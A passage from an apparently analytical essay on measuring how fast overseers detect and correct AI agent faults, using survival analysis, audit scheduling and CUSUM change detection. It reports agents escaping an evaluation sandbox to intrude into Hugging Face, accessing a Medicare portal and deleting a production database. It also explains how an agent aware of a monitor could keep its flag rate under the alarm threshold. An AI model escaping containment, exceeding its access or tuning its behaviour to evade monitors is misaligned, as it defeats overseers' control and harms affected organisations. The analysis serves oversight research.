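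F_C(t) = Σ S(tᵢ−) · dᵢ/nᵢ, summed over all correction dates tᵢ up to t.

Here dᵢ is the number of corrections on that date, nᵢ is the number of faults open and under observation just before it, and S(tᵢ−) is the estimated probability that a fault is still open at that point. Counting no-return events instead of corrections in the same formula gives the incidence of irreversibility.

Take ten invented faults, each followed from its own onset:

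| Day | Open and observed | Event | Probability still open beforehand | Corrected so far | Past no return so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Correction | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | No return | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 8 | Correction | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 7 | Observation ends | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 6 | Correction | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5 | No return | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
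| 12 | 4 | Observation ends | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 3 | Correction | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 2 | No return | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 1 | Observation ends | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Until day 6, each event adds 0.10 to the estimated probability of its outcome. The correction on day 8 adds 0.70 × 1/6, or about 0.117, because the 0.10 for the fault that dropped out on day 6 is divided equally among the six that remain. By day 30, the estimate is 47 percent corrected in time, 37 percent irreversible and 16 percent still open. Dividing the four corrections by all ten faults would give 40 percent corrected in time, and dividing by the seven faults with a known ending would give 57 percent.

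The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the usual method for a single kind of event. An analyst might apply it here by counting the three irreversible faults as censored, as if observation of them had ended. The estimated probability of avoiding correction is then 9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 2/3, or 0.44, so the probability of correction is 0.56 instead of 0.47. The same method gives 0.64 for the probability of no return. The two probabilities add up to 1.21, but their sum cannot exceed 1 because only one of the two events can come first.

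Kaplan–Meier also redistributes the weight of a censored fault to the faults that remain. This is reasonable for a deployment that happened to end on day 6, but it makes no sense for the fault that became irreversible on day 3, because that fault can no longer be corrected in time.

The error grows as the records cover more time. If both hazards are 0.1 per day, the true probability that correction comes first and within ten days is ½(1 − exp(−2)), or 0.43, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate tends to 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63, in large samples. Over longer periods, the true probability approaches 0.5 and the Kaplan–Meier estimate approaches 1. An operator relying on that estimate would conclude that the overseers eventually correct every fault in time, although they are too late for half.

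### Selection by discovery

One of the ten faults was still open on day 30. In a real deployment, people might not have known it existed. Most faults enter the records because somebody found them, so the slowest detections are missing altogether. Statisticians call this truncation, as distinct from censoring, where a fault appears in the records with an incomplete time.

Suppose detection has a constant hazard and takes 60 days on average, but the records include only faults that overseers found within 30 days of onset. The average lag in the records is then

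60 − 30·exp(−0.5)/(1 − exp(−0.5)) ≈ 13.8 days.

The overseers look more than four times as fast as they are, and 61 percent of the faults are missing.

An analyst who knows about the 30-day limit can correct for it in principle, but the records contain little information about longer detection times. If detection took 600 days on average, the recorded average would be 14.9 days, barely different from 13.8, because detections from a very slow process are spread almost evenly over a 30-day window. With 50 recorded faults, the standard error of the average is about 1.2 days, so a recorded average of 13.8 days would be compatible with a true average of one month or of several years. A longer window helps a great deal. With 180 days, the records would include 95 percent of the faults and show an average lag of 51 days. Faults that the available oversight would never find would be missing from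 the records however long the window was.

Finding faults through the harm they cause has the opposite effect on W. If a firm records a fault only after a customer complains of damage, its records contain few of the faults that engineers fixed in the first week. Irreversible faults are then overrepresented, and the estimate of W is too low. Planted faults avoid both problems because the team has a complete list of them. Searching a random sample of old logs also finds faults that never set off an alarm, although it misses any that the searchers can't recognise.

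### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists events going back to April, several of which could serve as the onset. The table gives the lag in days from each possible onset and from the first action in Hugging Face's timeline.

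| Possible onset | Hugging Face detects the intrusion (by 13 July) | OpenAI receives an alert (19 July) | OpenAI finds a likely link to Hugging Face (20 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April: agents first write a file of their own to a shared internal service | – | 90 | 91 |
| 12 May: agents start leaving messages there | – | 68 | 69 |
| 26 June: agents gain administrator access to the service | – | 23 | 24 |
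| 8 July: agents reach the internet after OpenAI rebuilds the service | – | 11 | 12 |
| 9 July: first action in Hugging Face's timeline | at most 4 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 July: compromise of Hugging Face's production systems begins | at most 2 | 8 | 9 |

The dashes mark events inside OpenAI's environment, which Hugging Face could not see. Hugging Face's detection date is approximate. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives the date only as "earlier this week". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, so detection must have happened by then.

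The lag therefore ranges from at most 2 days to 91 days. 8 July seems the best onset for the intrusion itself, and OpenAI starts its account of the relevant events on that date. An analyst studying unsanctioned cooperation between agents would have good reason to start on 12 May instead.

The choice of overseer depends on the right in question. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model was behind them. Only OpenAI could stop or change the agents, so a correction right over the AI system should be measured from OpenAI's detection. Hugging Face's detection was at least six days earlier.

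A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. If the onset was 26 June and the 27 June alert counts as recognition, D was 1 day and the response took at least 22 days. If recognition came only with the alert of 19 July, D was 23 days and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. Either way, C is 23 days if the correction is dated to when responders began stopping the runs. An analyst who is unsure when people understood a fault can therefore still estimate W, but can't tell whether the operator needs better detection or faster decisions.

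A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to discover that agents had administrator access. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. We can treat this as one fault with a failed correction, or as two faults, the first of which took 9 days to detect. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

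The end of R is just as debatable. Responders began to stop the evaluation on 19 July and had blocked new runs by 20 July. By 23 July they reported that all workloads using the model family were shut down. OpenAI stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had overlooked. R was about a day at most if the main loss is further damage from that evaluation, or ten days if any further use of the models counts.

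Neither company has established whether or when the case passed a point of no return, so an analyst has to enter "not established" in that field. The case can contribute to estimates of D and R, but the analyst shouldn't classify it as a timely correction or an irreversible loss. It should also count as a single record, because the same alerts and decisions applied to all of the about 700 agents that took part in the intrusion. For such cases, Bouke proposes calculating uncertainty by resampling whole groups of connected runs, not individual ones.

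### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity. It found that one of its agents had accessed a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. This is the case with the 54-day developer detection lag in Bouke's audit.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accesses the portal | 18 June | 0 |
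| OpenAI discovers the access | 11 August or mid-August | 54 to about 58 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 84 |
| Staff read the email | 11 September | 85 |
| Services Australia informs the national cybersecurity authorities | 15 September | 89 |
| Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 96 |

The discovery dates conflict. Bouke gives 11 August, while *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a secondary account, cites OpenAI for mid-August. *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware) mentions only a review in August. The most sensible entry is a range of 11 to 15 August, and the uncertainty makes little difference to the lag.

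The choice of overseer matters much more. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, so D was 85 days for Services Australia, even though OpenAI had known for about a month. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". That month was part of the response for OpenAI but part of D for the agency, which could not repair a weakness it had not heard of. Adding OpenAI's response delay to the agency's detection time would count the month twice.

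The fields for effective correction and no return remain blank. The Australian government ordered a forensic investigation after the disclosure, and the points still in dispute included a claim that the agent had written files to an internal server.

The two cases are also connected, because the intrusion into Hugging Face led to the review that uncovered the access to the portal. Without the intrusion, that access might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Estimators that treat every fault as independent do not account for this connection. A single serious incident can shorten many detection times at once, and the older faults found in the resulting review raise the overseers' average recorded lag just as they are becoming more thorough.

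### What published reports leave out

Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 to find out whether hazards could be estimated from them. An incident qualified only if it had a primary source, such as the developer's own report. An evaluation qualified if its agents took more than one step and it measured at least one relevant behaviour, such as unauthorised action or stopping on an impossible task. The search ended when two consecutive rounds of queries found nothing new. The answers were recorded on a fixed form, and a script used them to determine which hazards the published data could identify.

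Of the 22 incidents, 12 occurred in evaluations, 6 in internal tests, 3 in training or evaluation environments that reached public services and only 1 in deployment, so they are a poor guide to lags in ordinary use. Agents caused an effect outside their authorised scope in 20 incidents, and the environment gave them open access to the outside in 19. According to the reports, the agent carried on instead of stopping in 13 cases, and it is unclear whether it stopped in 5. Most of the evaluation incidents have no detection date.

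The collection is also subject to selection by discovery, because it omits incidents disclosed after the search ended on 26 September. An incident from mid-July could be included only if somebody disclosed it within about ten weeks.

The evaluations are more systematic, but each omits something:

| What the evaluation records or releases | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
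| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these as outcomes in their own right | 20 |
| An exhausted budget separately from failure, at least in part | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Data for each step, at least in part | 26 |
| Every field needed to estimate all the competing hazards | 0 |

Counting runs that exhaust their budget as failures is particularly damaging. With the slow agent from Bouke's model, about 82 of 100 runs are unfinished after ten attempts. If the evaluation reports those as failures, readers can't see that half of the finished runs ended in escape, or that longer runs would be more dangerous.

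The outcome may also not reflect what the agent tried to do. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, yet a log of only final outcomes would show an agent that never stopped.

Published totals still allow some comparisons. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from this unsolved group. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents may have made many more attempts at the unsolved tasks, so this figure is not a ratio of hazards.

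One limit of the audit is that a single auditor extracted the answers, using questions from that auditor's own model. A second extractor re-coded key questions for all 22 incidents and a sample of 30 evaluations without seeing the first answers. The two agreed on safe stopping in 77 percent of incidents, but on whether the task was feasible in only 55 percent, mostly because one had inferred an answer where the other had written "unknown". For evaluations, they agreed only half the time on what counted as one attempt. A third pass re-coded 50 evaluations from the original material, and the other 52 rest on one reading. The count of 20 in the third row of the table could be from 19 to 27, depending on how one treats unclear answers. The count in the last row remains zero even under the most generous treatment.

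Under Bouke's proposed standard, incident reports would include the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure, which would make detection times available. The standard doesn't call for the date of an effective correction or of the point of no return, so a report could meet it in full and still leave W unknown.

### How often anyone stopped the system

Two larger collections of incidents come closer to measuring failed corrections. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, of which 1,213 remained in the analysis. There was no stop in roughly 80 percent of those.

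The other 20 percent is not an estimate of W, because somebody may have stopped the system long after the loss became permanent, and a collection of harms excludes systems that people stopped before they did any harm. The coding may also contain shared errors, because two language models trained on similar text can misread a report in the same way. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, Perez found that people mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system in cases of informational, economic and societal harm. For physical harms and for agents, they mostly lacked the technical capacity, so clearer authority alone would often not have been enough.

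Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classify 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 kinds of failure. An incident can belong to several kinds at once, so these four rows cannot be added together:

| Kind of failure | Incidents out of 695 | With low autonomy | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 (22%) | 114 | 38 |
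| The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it in time | 60 (9%) | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human fails | 42 (6%) | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected cannot undo or remedy the result | 42 (6%) | 22 | 20 |

In the first row D is too long, in the second there is too little time left to respond, and in the third R is very long or never ends. Highly autonomous agents were involved in 54 of the 60 incidents in the second row, but in only 242 of the 695 overall. In one of the 60, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. This fits the idea that faster agents shorten N, but a deleted database is also more newsworthy than a slow correction. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the relative size of the counts, which cover publicly reported incidents and don't measure how common each failure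 is in use.

Their selection rules also affect what can be inferred from the counts. They excluded 52 candidate records because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, a rule that could exclude fully successful corrections. They also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, about 230 incidents would be missing. None of the 23 required a new failure category, so the classification looks more reliable than the counts.

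### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

Even with better records, the shape of the hazard would be hard to infer. As with the mixture of easy and hard faults, tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce a combined curve that looks as if the hazard were falling. This problem affects data from the evaluation organisation METR, which plots how often an agent succeeds at a task against the time a human needs for it. Several analysts fitted survival curves to these data and concluded that an agent's hazard of failing declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that the curves cannot support this conclusion, because they combine many tasks.

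The proof concerns curves of the form

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the success rate for tasks of length t and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose each task has a Weibull hazard of shape k, multiplied by a difficulty that varies between tasks but doesn't depend on their length. For any k of at least β, some distribution of difficulty produces exactly this curve. If β is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). More tasks would pin down the curve more precisely but would not help to choose between these explanations.

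Repeated runs of the same task can help separate chance from differences in task difficulty. For example, an agent might succeed in half of all first attempts. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task both succeed a quarter of the time. If, at the other extreme, half of the tasks are trivial and half are impossible, both runs succeed half the time.

The same idea works for hazards. Under a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to as much risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty. If the hazard falls during a task, the single run has to be longer than two hours to carry the same risk, and if the hazard rises, it can be shorter. In general, the probability that two runs of length t both succeed equals S(2^(1/k)·t). For β = 0.8 and h = 60 minutes, this gives:

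| Hazard within a task | One run of a 60-minute task succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Length at which one run succeeds equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 143 minutes |
| Constant (k = 1) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 120 minutes |
| Rising (k = 2) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 85 minutes |

This requires the runs to be independent given the task. If two runs fail because the same server went down, their agreement looks like a difference in difficulty and pushes the estimate of k upwards. Comparing runs from different batches reduces this problem. Interpreting k as a hazard within a task also requires a two-hour task to be like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Nobody can check this when each task has only one length.

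The method found no evidence of a falling hazard in any model in METR's data. In an earlier release of the data, runs from different batches gave evidence of a rising hazard for all five leading models. In a newer release, they did so for three of the five leading models that the test could cover. When the analysis of all pairs of runs was limited to tasks that people had actually timed, it found evidence of a rising hazard for none of the ten leading models. The data therefore undermine the claim that hazards fall, but the evidence that they rise is much weaker.

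Overseers can use the same test on their own detection hazard. Suppose a team plants equal numbers of the frailty model's easy and hard faults, which have constant detection hazards of 0.3 and 1/30 per day. After ten days, a single reviewer has missed 38 percent of them. If two reviewers work separately on every fault for ten days, together they miss 26 percent, the same share one reviewer would miss after twenty days. If all the faults were equally hard and the hazard fell over time, together they would miss only 0.38², or about 15 percent.

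A manager's response would depend on why the detection hazard fell. If reviewers lose concentration, replacing them after ten days could restore the hazard. If the remaining faults are harder to find, a fresh reviewer with the same tools is no more likely to find them, and the team needs a different detection method.

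## Choosing audit intervals and alarm thresholds

Operators can control the detection time D only indirectly, by choosing how often people audit an agent and how much evidence a continuous monitor needs before it raises an alarm. Frequent audits take staff time, and a sensitive alarm often goes off when nothing is wrong. To keep the formulas short, we again assume that correction immediately follows detection. With a constant hazard of irreversibility, a fixed response delay r would multiply each W by exp(−μr), as before.

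### Periodic audits

Suppose auditors examine an agent every τ days and recognise every fault that is present. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two audits, the wait until the next audit is spread evenly between 0 and τ. Averaging the chance that the fault is still reversible over this wait gives

W = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ exp(−μt) dt = [1 − exp(−μτ)]/(μτ).

If τ and the mean of N are both 30 days, μτ is 1 and W is 0.63.

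Now let each audit recognise a fault with probability q, the audit's sensitivity, and let misses be independent. The auditors find the fault at the j-th audit after onset with probability q(1 − q)^(j−1). Every missed audit adds τ days, which multiplies the chance that the fault is still reversible by exp(−μτ). Summing over all audits gives a geometric series, and the result is

W = q / [1 − (1 − q)·exp(−μτ)] · [1 − exp(−μτ)]/(μτ).

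With q at 0.5 and both times still at 30 days, W drops to 0.39. Audits would have to take place about every 11 days to match a perfect monthly audit. More frequent audits can make up for the misses only because the misses are independent. If every audit misses the same half of all faults, W is 0.32 for monthly audits and cannot exceed 0.5 at any frequency.

The audit schedule also matters if an agent can exploit it. A fault that begins just after a perfect monthly audit goes undetected for the full 30 days, so W is 0.37. If audits instead happen at random times, at a constant rate averaging one every 30 days, the detection hazard is constant and W is 0.50 no matter when the fault begins. Random audits are therefore worse than regular ones against accidental faults, but better against an agent that times its actions.

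Maintenance engineers have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) builds on work by Christer, in which the "delay time" is the period between a hidden defect and the failure it causes. In *An asymptotical method to estimate the parameters of a deteriorating system* (2013), the system is repaired after it fails or after the first inspection following the damage, whichever comes first. The delay time corresponds to N, but a machine's failure is usually obvious, while an AI fault can become irreversible without anybody noticing.

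To choose τ, let A be the cost of one audit and g the average daily loss from faults if nobody corrected any. The total daily cost is A/τ + g(1 − W). With perfect audits, it is lowest when

(1 + μτ)·exp(−μτ) = 1 − Aμ/g.

Suppose each fault causes a loss of 1,000, one fault occurs every 1,000 days (so g is 1), and an audit costs 2. The best audit interval is 12.6 days if N averages 30 days, 8.2 days if it averages 10, and 6.9 days if it averages 3. If N averages 2 days or less, no audit schedule pays for itself, because an audit can save only the faults that are open and still reversible when it takes place, and these are worth at most g/μ on average. As faults become irreversible faster, the operator should therefore audit more often at first, but eventually stop auditing and spend the money on keeping faults reversible for longer.

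### Turning daily evidence into an alarm

A continuous monitor receives new evidence every day, most of it ambiguous. Suppose an automated check flags something in an agent's work on 10 percent of normal days and on 50 percent of days after a fault has begun. A flag is then five times as likely with a fault as without one, and a day without a flag is 0.56 times as likely. The theory of quickest change detection describes how to combine these likelihood ratios over time.

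Albert Shiryaev formulated the Bayesian version in the 1960s. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*, it assumes that the fault begins with a known probability ρ on each day on which it has not yet begun. The aim is to minimise the average delay while keeping the probability of an alarm before onset at or below a limit α. The best rule tracks the probability p that the fault has already begun. Each day it first allows for a new onset, p′ = p + (1 − p)ρ, and then applies the day's likelihood ratio L:

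new p = p′L / (p′L + 1 − p′).

The alarm goes off when p reaches a threshold, and a threshold of 1 − α is always high enough to meet the limit. If ρ is 0.01 and p starts at 0, three flags in a row raise p to 5, then 23, then 61 percent.

Few operators know ρ for a new system. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page devised for factory quality control, doesn't need it:

1. Take the logarithm of the day's likelihood ratio, here +1.61 for a flag and −0.59 for no flag.
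2. Add it to the running sum.
3. If the sum is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b.

In the following example the fault begins on day 6 and the threshold is 6.9:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
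| Sum | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The isolated flag on day 2 fades within three days, while the flags after onset add up to an alarm on day 14. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains that the reset prevents a long normal period from leaving the sum far below zero, where evidence of a fault would first have to make up the deficit. Without the reset, the sum in this example would average about −37 after 100 normal days and need 72 days after onset to climb back to zero.

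Gary Lorden gave CUSUM a theoretical justification in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Lorden's work, points out that when the onset date is unknown, no rule has the shortest delay for every possible date. Lorden therefore took the average delay for each onset date and each possible record before it, and scored each rule by the largest of these averages. The best rule has the lowest score among those whose mean time to a false alarm is at least γ. Lorden proved that CUSUM achieves this in the limit of large γ, and Moustakides later proved that it does so exactly, for independent observations with known distributions.

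### How long the evidence takes

A threshold of log(γ), using the natural logarithm, guarantees a mean time between false alarms of at least γ. For large γ, the average delay is then approximately

log(γ)/I,

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio per day after onset, or the information gained per day. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, cite a proof that no other rule can improve on this in the limit. In the example, I is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.5. If the fault raised the share of flagged days only from 10 to 26 percent, I would be about 0.1.

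With γ = 1,000 days and N averaging 30 days, the formula gives:

| Information per day | Average delay | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 days | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 14 days | 0.63 |

These values of W treat the delay as fixed. Real delays vary, which raises W when the hazard is constant. The formula also predicts the delay poorly unless false alarms are extremely rare. Even with a more refined estimate for Shiryaev's rule, Veeravalli and Banerjee predicted a delay of 10.3 observations at a false-alarm probability of 12 percent, but their simulations gave 6.9.

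We can do better by treating the running sum as a continuous process with normally distributed changes. A threshold b then gives a mean time between false alarms of (e^b − b − 1)/I and an average delay of (b − 1 + e^(−b))/I. Writing s for √(1 + 4μ/I), the timely-correction probability is

W = 2s / [(s + 1)·e^((s−1)b/2) + (s − 1)·e^(−(s+1)b/2)].

For the same γ of 1,000 days, the weak signal now has a delay of 37 days and a W of 0.35, and the strong signal has a delay of 10 days and a W of 0.72. The weak signal is much more useful than the simple formula implies, though it still saves only about half as many faults as the strong one.

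### Average delay or a timely alarm

Minimising the average delay gives every extra day the same weight, but when the hazard of irreversibility is constant, the first days matter most. Minimising the average may therefore direct effort towards delays that are already so long that shortening them makes little difference.

H. Vincent Poor studied a penalty that fits this case better. In Halme and Koivunen's notation, a delay of d days costs

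(β^d − 1)/(β − 1).

If β is above 1, each further day adds more to the penalty than the last, as when losses compound; if it is below 1, the penalty levels off. Setting β = exp(−μ) makes the penalty proportional to 1 − exp(−μd), the probability that a fault with a constant hazard μ has become irreversible after d days. Minimising the average penalty is then the same as maximising W. Poor proved that a modified CUSUM minimises this penalty in the worst case. The only change is to add log(β) to each day's evidence, which here means subtracting μ. If N averages 30 days, a flag adds 1.58 instead of 1.61. If μ is greater than I, the modified sum tends to fall even after onset, and only an early run of strong evidence can trigger the alarm.

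*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule by maximising the probability of an alarm within a window of random length that has a constant chance of closing at each observation. In its simulations, with a signal two standard deviations above the noise and a false-alarm probability of 0.1 percent in any 20 observations, the rule succeeded 37 percent of the time when the window averaged 5 observations and 78 percent when it averaged 20. Ordinary CUSUM did almost as well, so an operator with a constant hazard of irreversibility loses little by using it, provided the threshold is right. However, CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule if the penalty for delay grows too quickly relative to the information, according to *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016).

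Fixed deadlines require a different rule. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, count an alarm as a success only if it comes within a set number of observations after onset. If only the first observation counts, the best rule raises an alarm whenever the latest observation alone is extreme enough, as Walter Shewhart's control charts did in the 1920s. With a longer window, the rule that maximises their average chance of success combines only the most recent observations, up to the length of the window. In their simulations, success becomes much more likely once the window is longer than log(γ)/I.

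This limits how rare false alarms can be. For the wholesaler's 14-day backups, log(γ)/I equals 14 days when false alarms come about every 1,100 days at I = 0.5, but every 4 days at I = 0.1. For an average delay of 14 days, the continuous approximation gives longer times between false alarms, 5,900 days at I = 0.5 and 67 days at I = 0.1, but the firm must still accept far more false alarms when the signal is weak.

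### Paying for false alarms

A monitoring procedure that averages 1,000 days between false alarms has about a 31 percent chance of raising at least one within a year. This figure treats the time to a false alarm as exponential, which *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows is approximately true for such procedures. An operator monitoring 100 independent agents this way should expect a false alarm every ten days.

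To find the best threshold, put a price on these alarms. Let each false alarm cost 20, and as before let a fault occur about once every 1,000 days and cost 1,000 if nobody corrects it in time. The daily value of the monitor, before running costs, is then W − 20/γ. With I at 0.5, the continuous approximation gives these optimal settings for CUSUM:

| Mean of N (days) | Threshold b | Days between false alarms | Average delay (days) | W |
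|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 1,150 | 10.7 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 5.4 | 430 | 8.8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 240 | 7.7 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 380 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1,300 | 11.0 | 0.02 |

As μ rises, the best threshold first falls and then rises. When N averages 30 days instead of 100, a lower threshold catches enough additional faults in time to justify more false alarms. When N averages only 2 days, nearly every alarm comes too late, so the operator does better with a higher threshold that reduces false alarms.

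Liang's *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that a larger penalty for delay leads to earlier stopping and, where the best rule is a threshold, to a lower threshold. The second half of the pattern above is consistent with this theorem, which requires the penalty for a further day to be at least as large at every moment. In the race against irreversibility, the t-th day of delay adds a fraction of about μ·exp(−μt) of the loss. A higher μ raises the penalty for the first days and lowers it for later ones, because by then there is probably nothing left to save. Liang's result is therefore a good guide only when the alarm usually comes well before the average N.

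### How well the assumptions fit AI systems

These methods assume the analyst knows how the system behaves before and after onset. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) frames the monitoring of deployed language models as change detection but lists many reasons normal behaviour may shift, including new users, different prompts, model updates and tool changes. In the flag example, suppose a new group of customers raises the share of flagged days from 10 to 27 percent with no fault present. The sum then no longer tends to fall, and false alarms come roughly every two months instead of at least 1,000 days apart.

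There may be no normal period on which to calibrate an alarm threshold. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model's reasoning deteriorates as a conversation gets longer, beginning with the first turn. The study also included conversations without this background decline, some with deliberate drift and some without. Detection rules developed on GPT-4o mini did badly when applied unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure detected 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. An operator who replaces the underlying model should therefore expect to recalibrate the monitor.

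If another language model scores the agent's work, that judge can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares methods for detecting such drift on two datasets. A rolling comparison of recent scores with earlier ones, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms in 75 and 67 percent of streams without drift. A calibrated method related to CUSUM limited false alarms but missed a subtle shift towards lenient scoring. The most successful method had a false-alarm rate of 3 percent and detected between 83 and 100 percent of the drifts, depending on the dataset and the kind of drift.

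That method has an "anytime-valid" guarantee, which is stricter than Lorden's. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines it as a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Under Lorden's guarantee with a γ of 1,000 days, a false alarm is certain eventually. The stricter guarantee suits an operator for whom one mistaken shutdown would be very damaging, but in a deployment that runs for years it generally requires more evidence and therefore a longer delay.

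The signal may also change after onset. Suppose the information per day grows steadily from zero to 0.5 over the first 30 days, perhaps because an agent makes only a few bad changes at first. Even if the analyst knows how the signal will grow, collecting evidence worth log(1,000) then takes about 29 days instead of 14, and the simple estimate of W falls from 0.63 to 0.38.

Finally, a faulty agent may adapt to the monitor. An agent that knew the rule in the flag example could keep the sum from rising steadily by limiting its harmful work so that no more than 26 percent of days produced a flag. This might also delay the point of no return. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for many possible strengths of attack at once, against an attacker that knows the rule and can see the current evidence. In 48 matched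 deployments, monitoring reduced the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81 and stopped 45 of the runs. It raised no alarms in 48 runs where the attacker was inactive. This is good protection against damage that builds up over many violations, but it would come too late if the first violation were irreversible.

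## Deciding whether to expand or pause when nothing has been reported

An alarm rule determines when evidence of a fault is strong enough to act on. On most days there is no alarm, but the operator still has to decide whether to give the agent more work, leave it as it is or scale it back. A month without reports may mean that the agent is sound, but it may also mean that nobody has found its fault yet, or that the damage became permanent without anybody noticing. The lack of reports supports expansion only to the extent that it makes an undiscovered fault or unnoticed permanent damage less likely.

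### The value of waiting for news

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, separately, Claude Henry analysed a similar choice about land. Building on a wilderness is irreversible, so an owner who waits can still choose either to preserve it or to build later. If people may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth, waiting has an additional value, called quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

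Suppose a firm uses an AI agent in one office and could extend it to all the others. Extending it would be irreversible because the firm would dismiss the staff who know the old procedure. Across the other offices, a sound agent would earn 10 per quarter and a faulty one would lose 30. The probability of a fault is 0.2, and the firm plans for two quarters. An investigation will show for certain whether the agent is faulty.

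| Choice | Result arrives before the second quarter | Result arrives after the second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Extend now | 4 | 4 |
| Wait one quarter, then decide | 8 | 2 |

Extending now earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per quarter on average. If the firm waits and learns the result in time, it extends only a sound agent and earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If the result comes too late, the firm must decide on the original odds and earns 2. The quasi-option value is the difference between learning in time and learning too late, 8 − 2 = 6. It is zero if the result will arrive after the firm has to decide, and the firm should then extend at once. It would also be zero if a faulty agent still earned the firm a little, because no result could change the decision.

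Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole, but that a bound relates the two. In an all-or-nothing choice like this one, quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. Here the investigation is worth only 4 to the firm, because without it the firm would extend immediately and earn 4 anyway.

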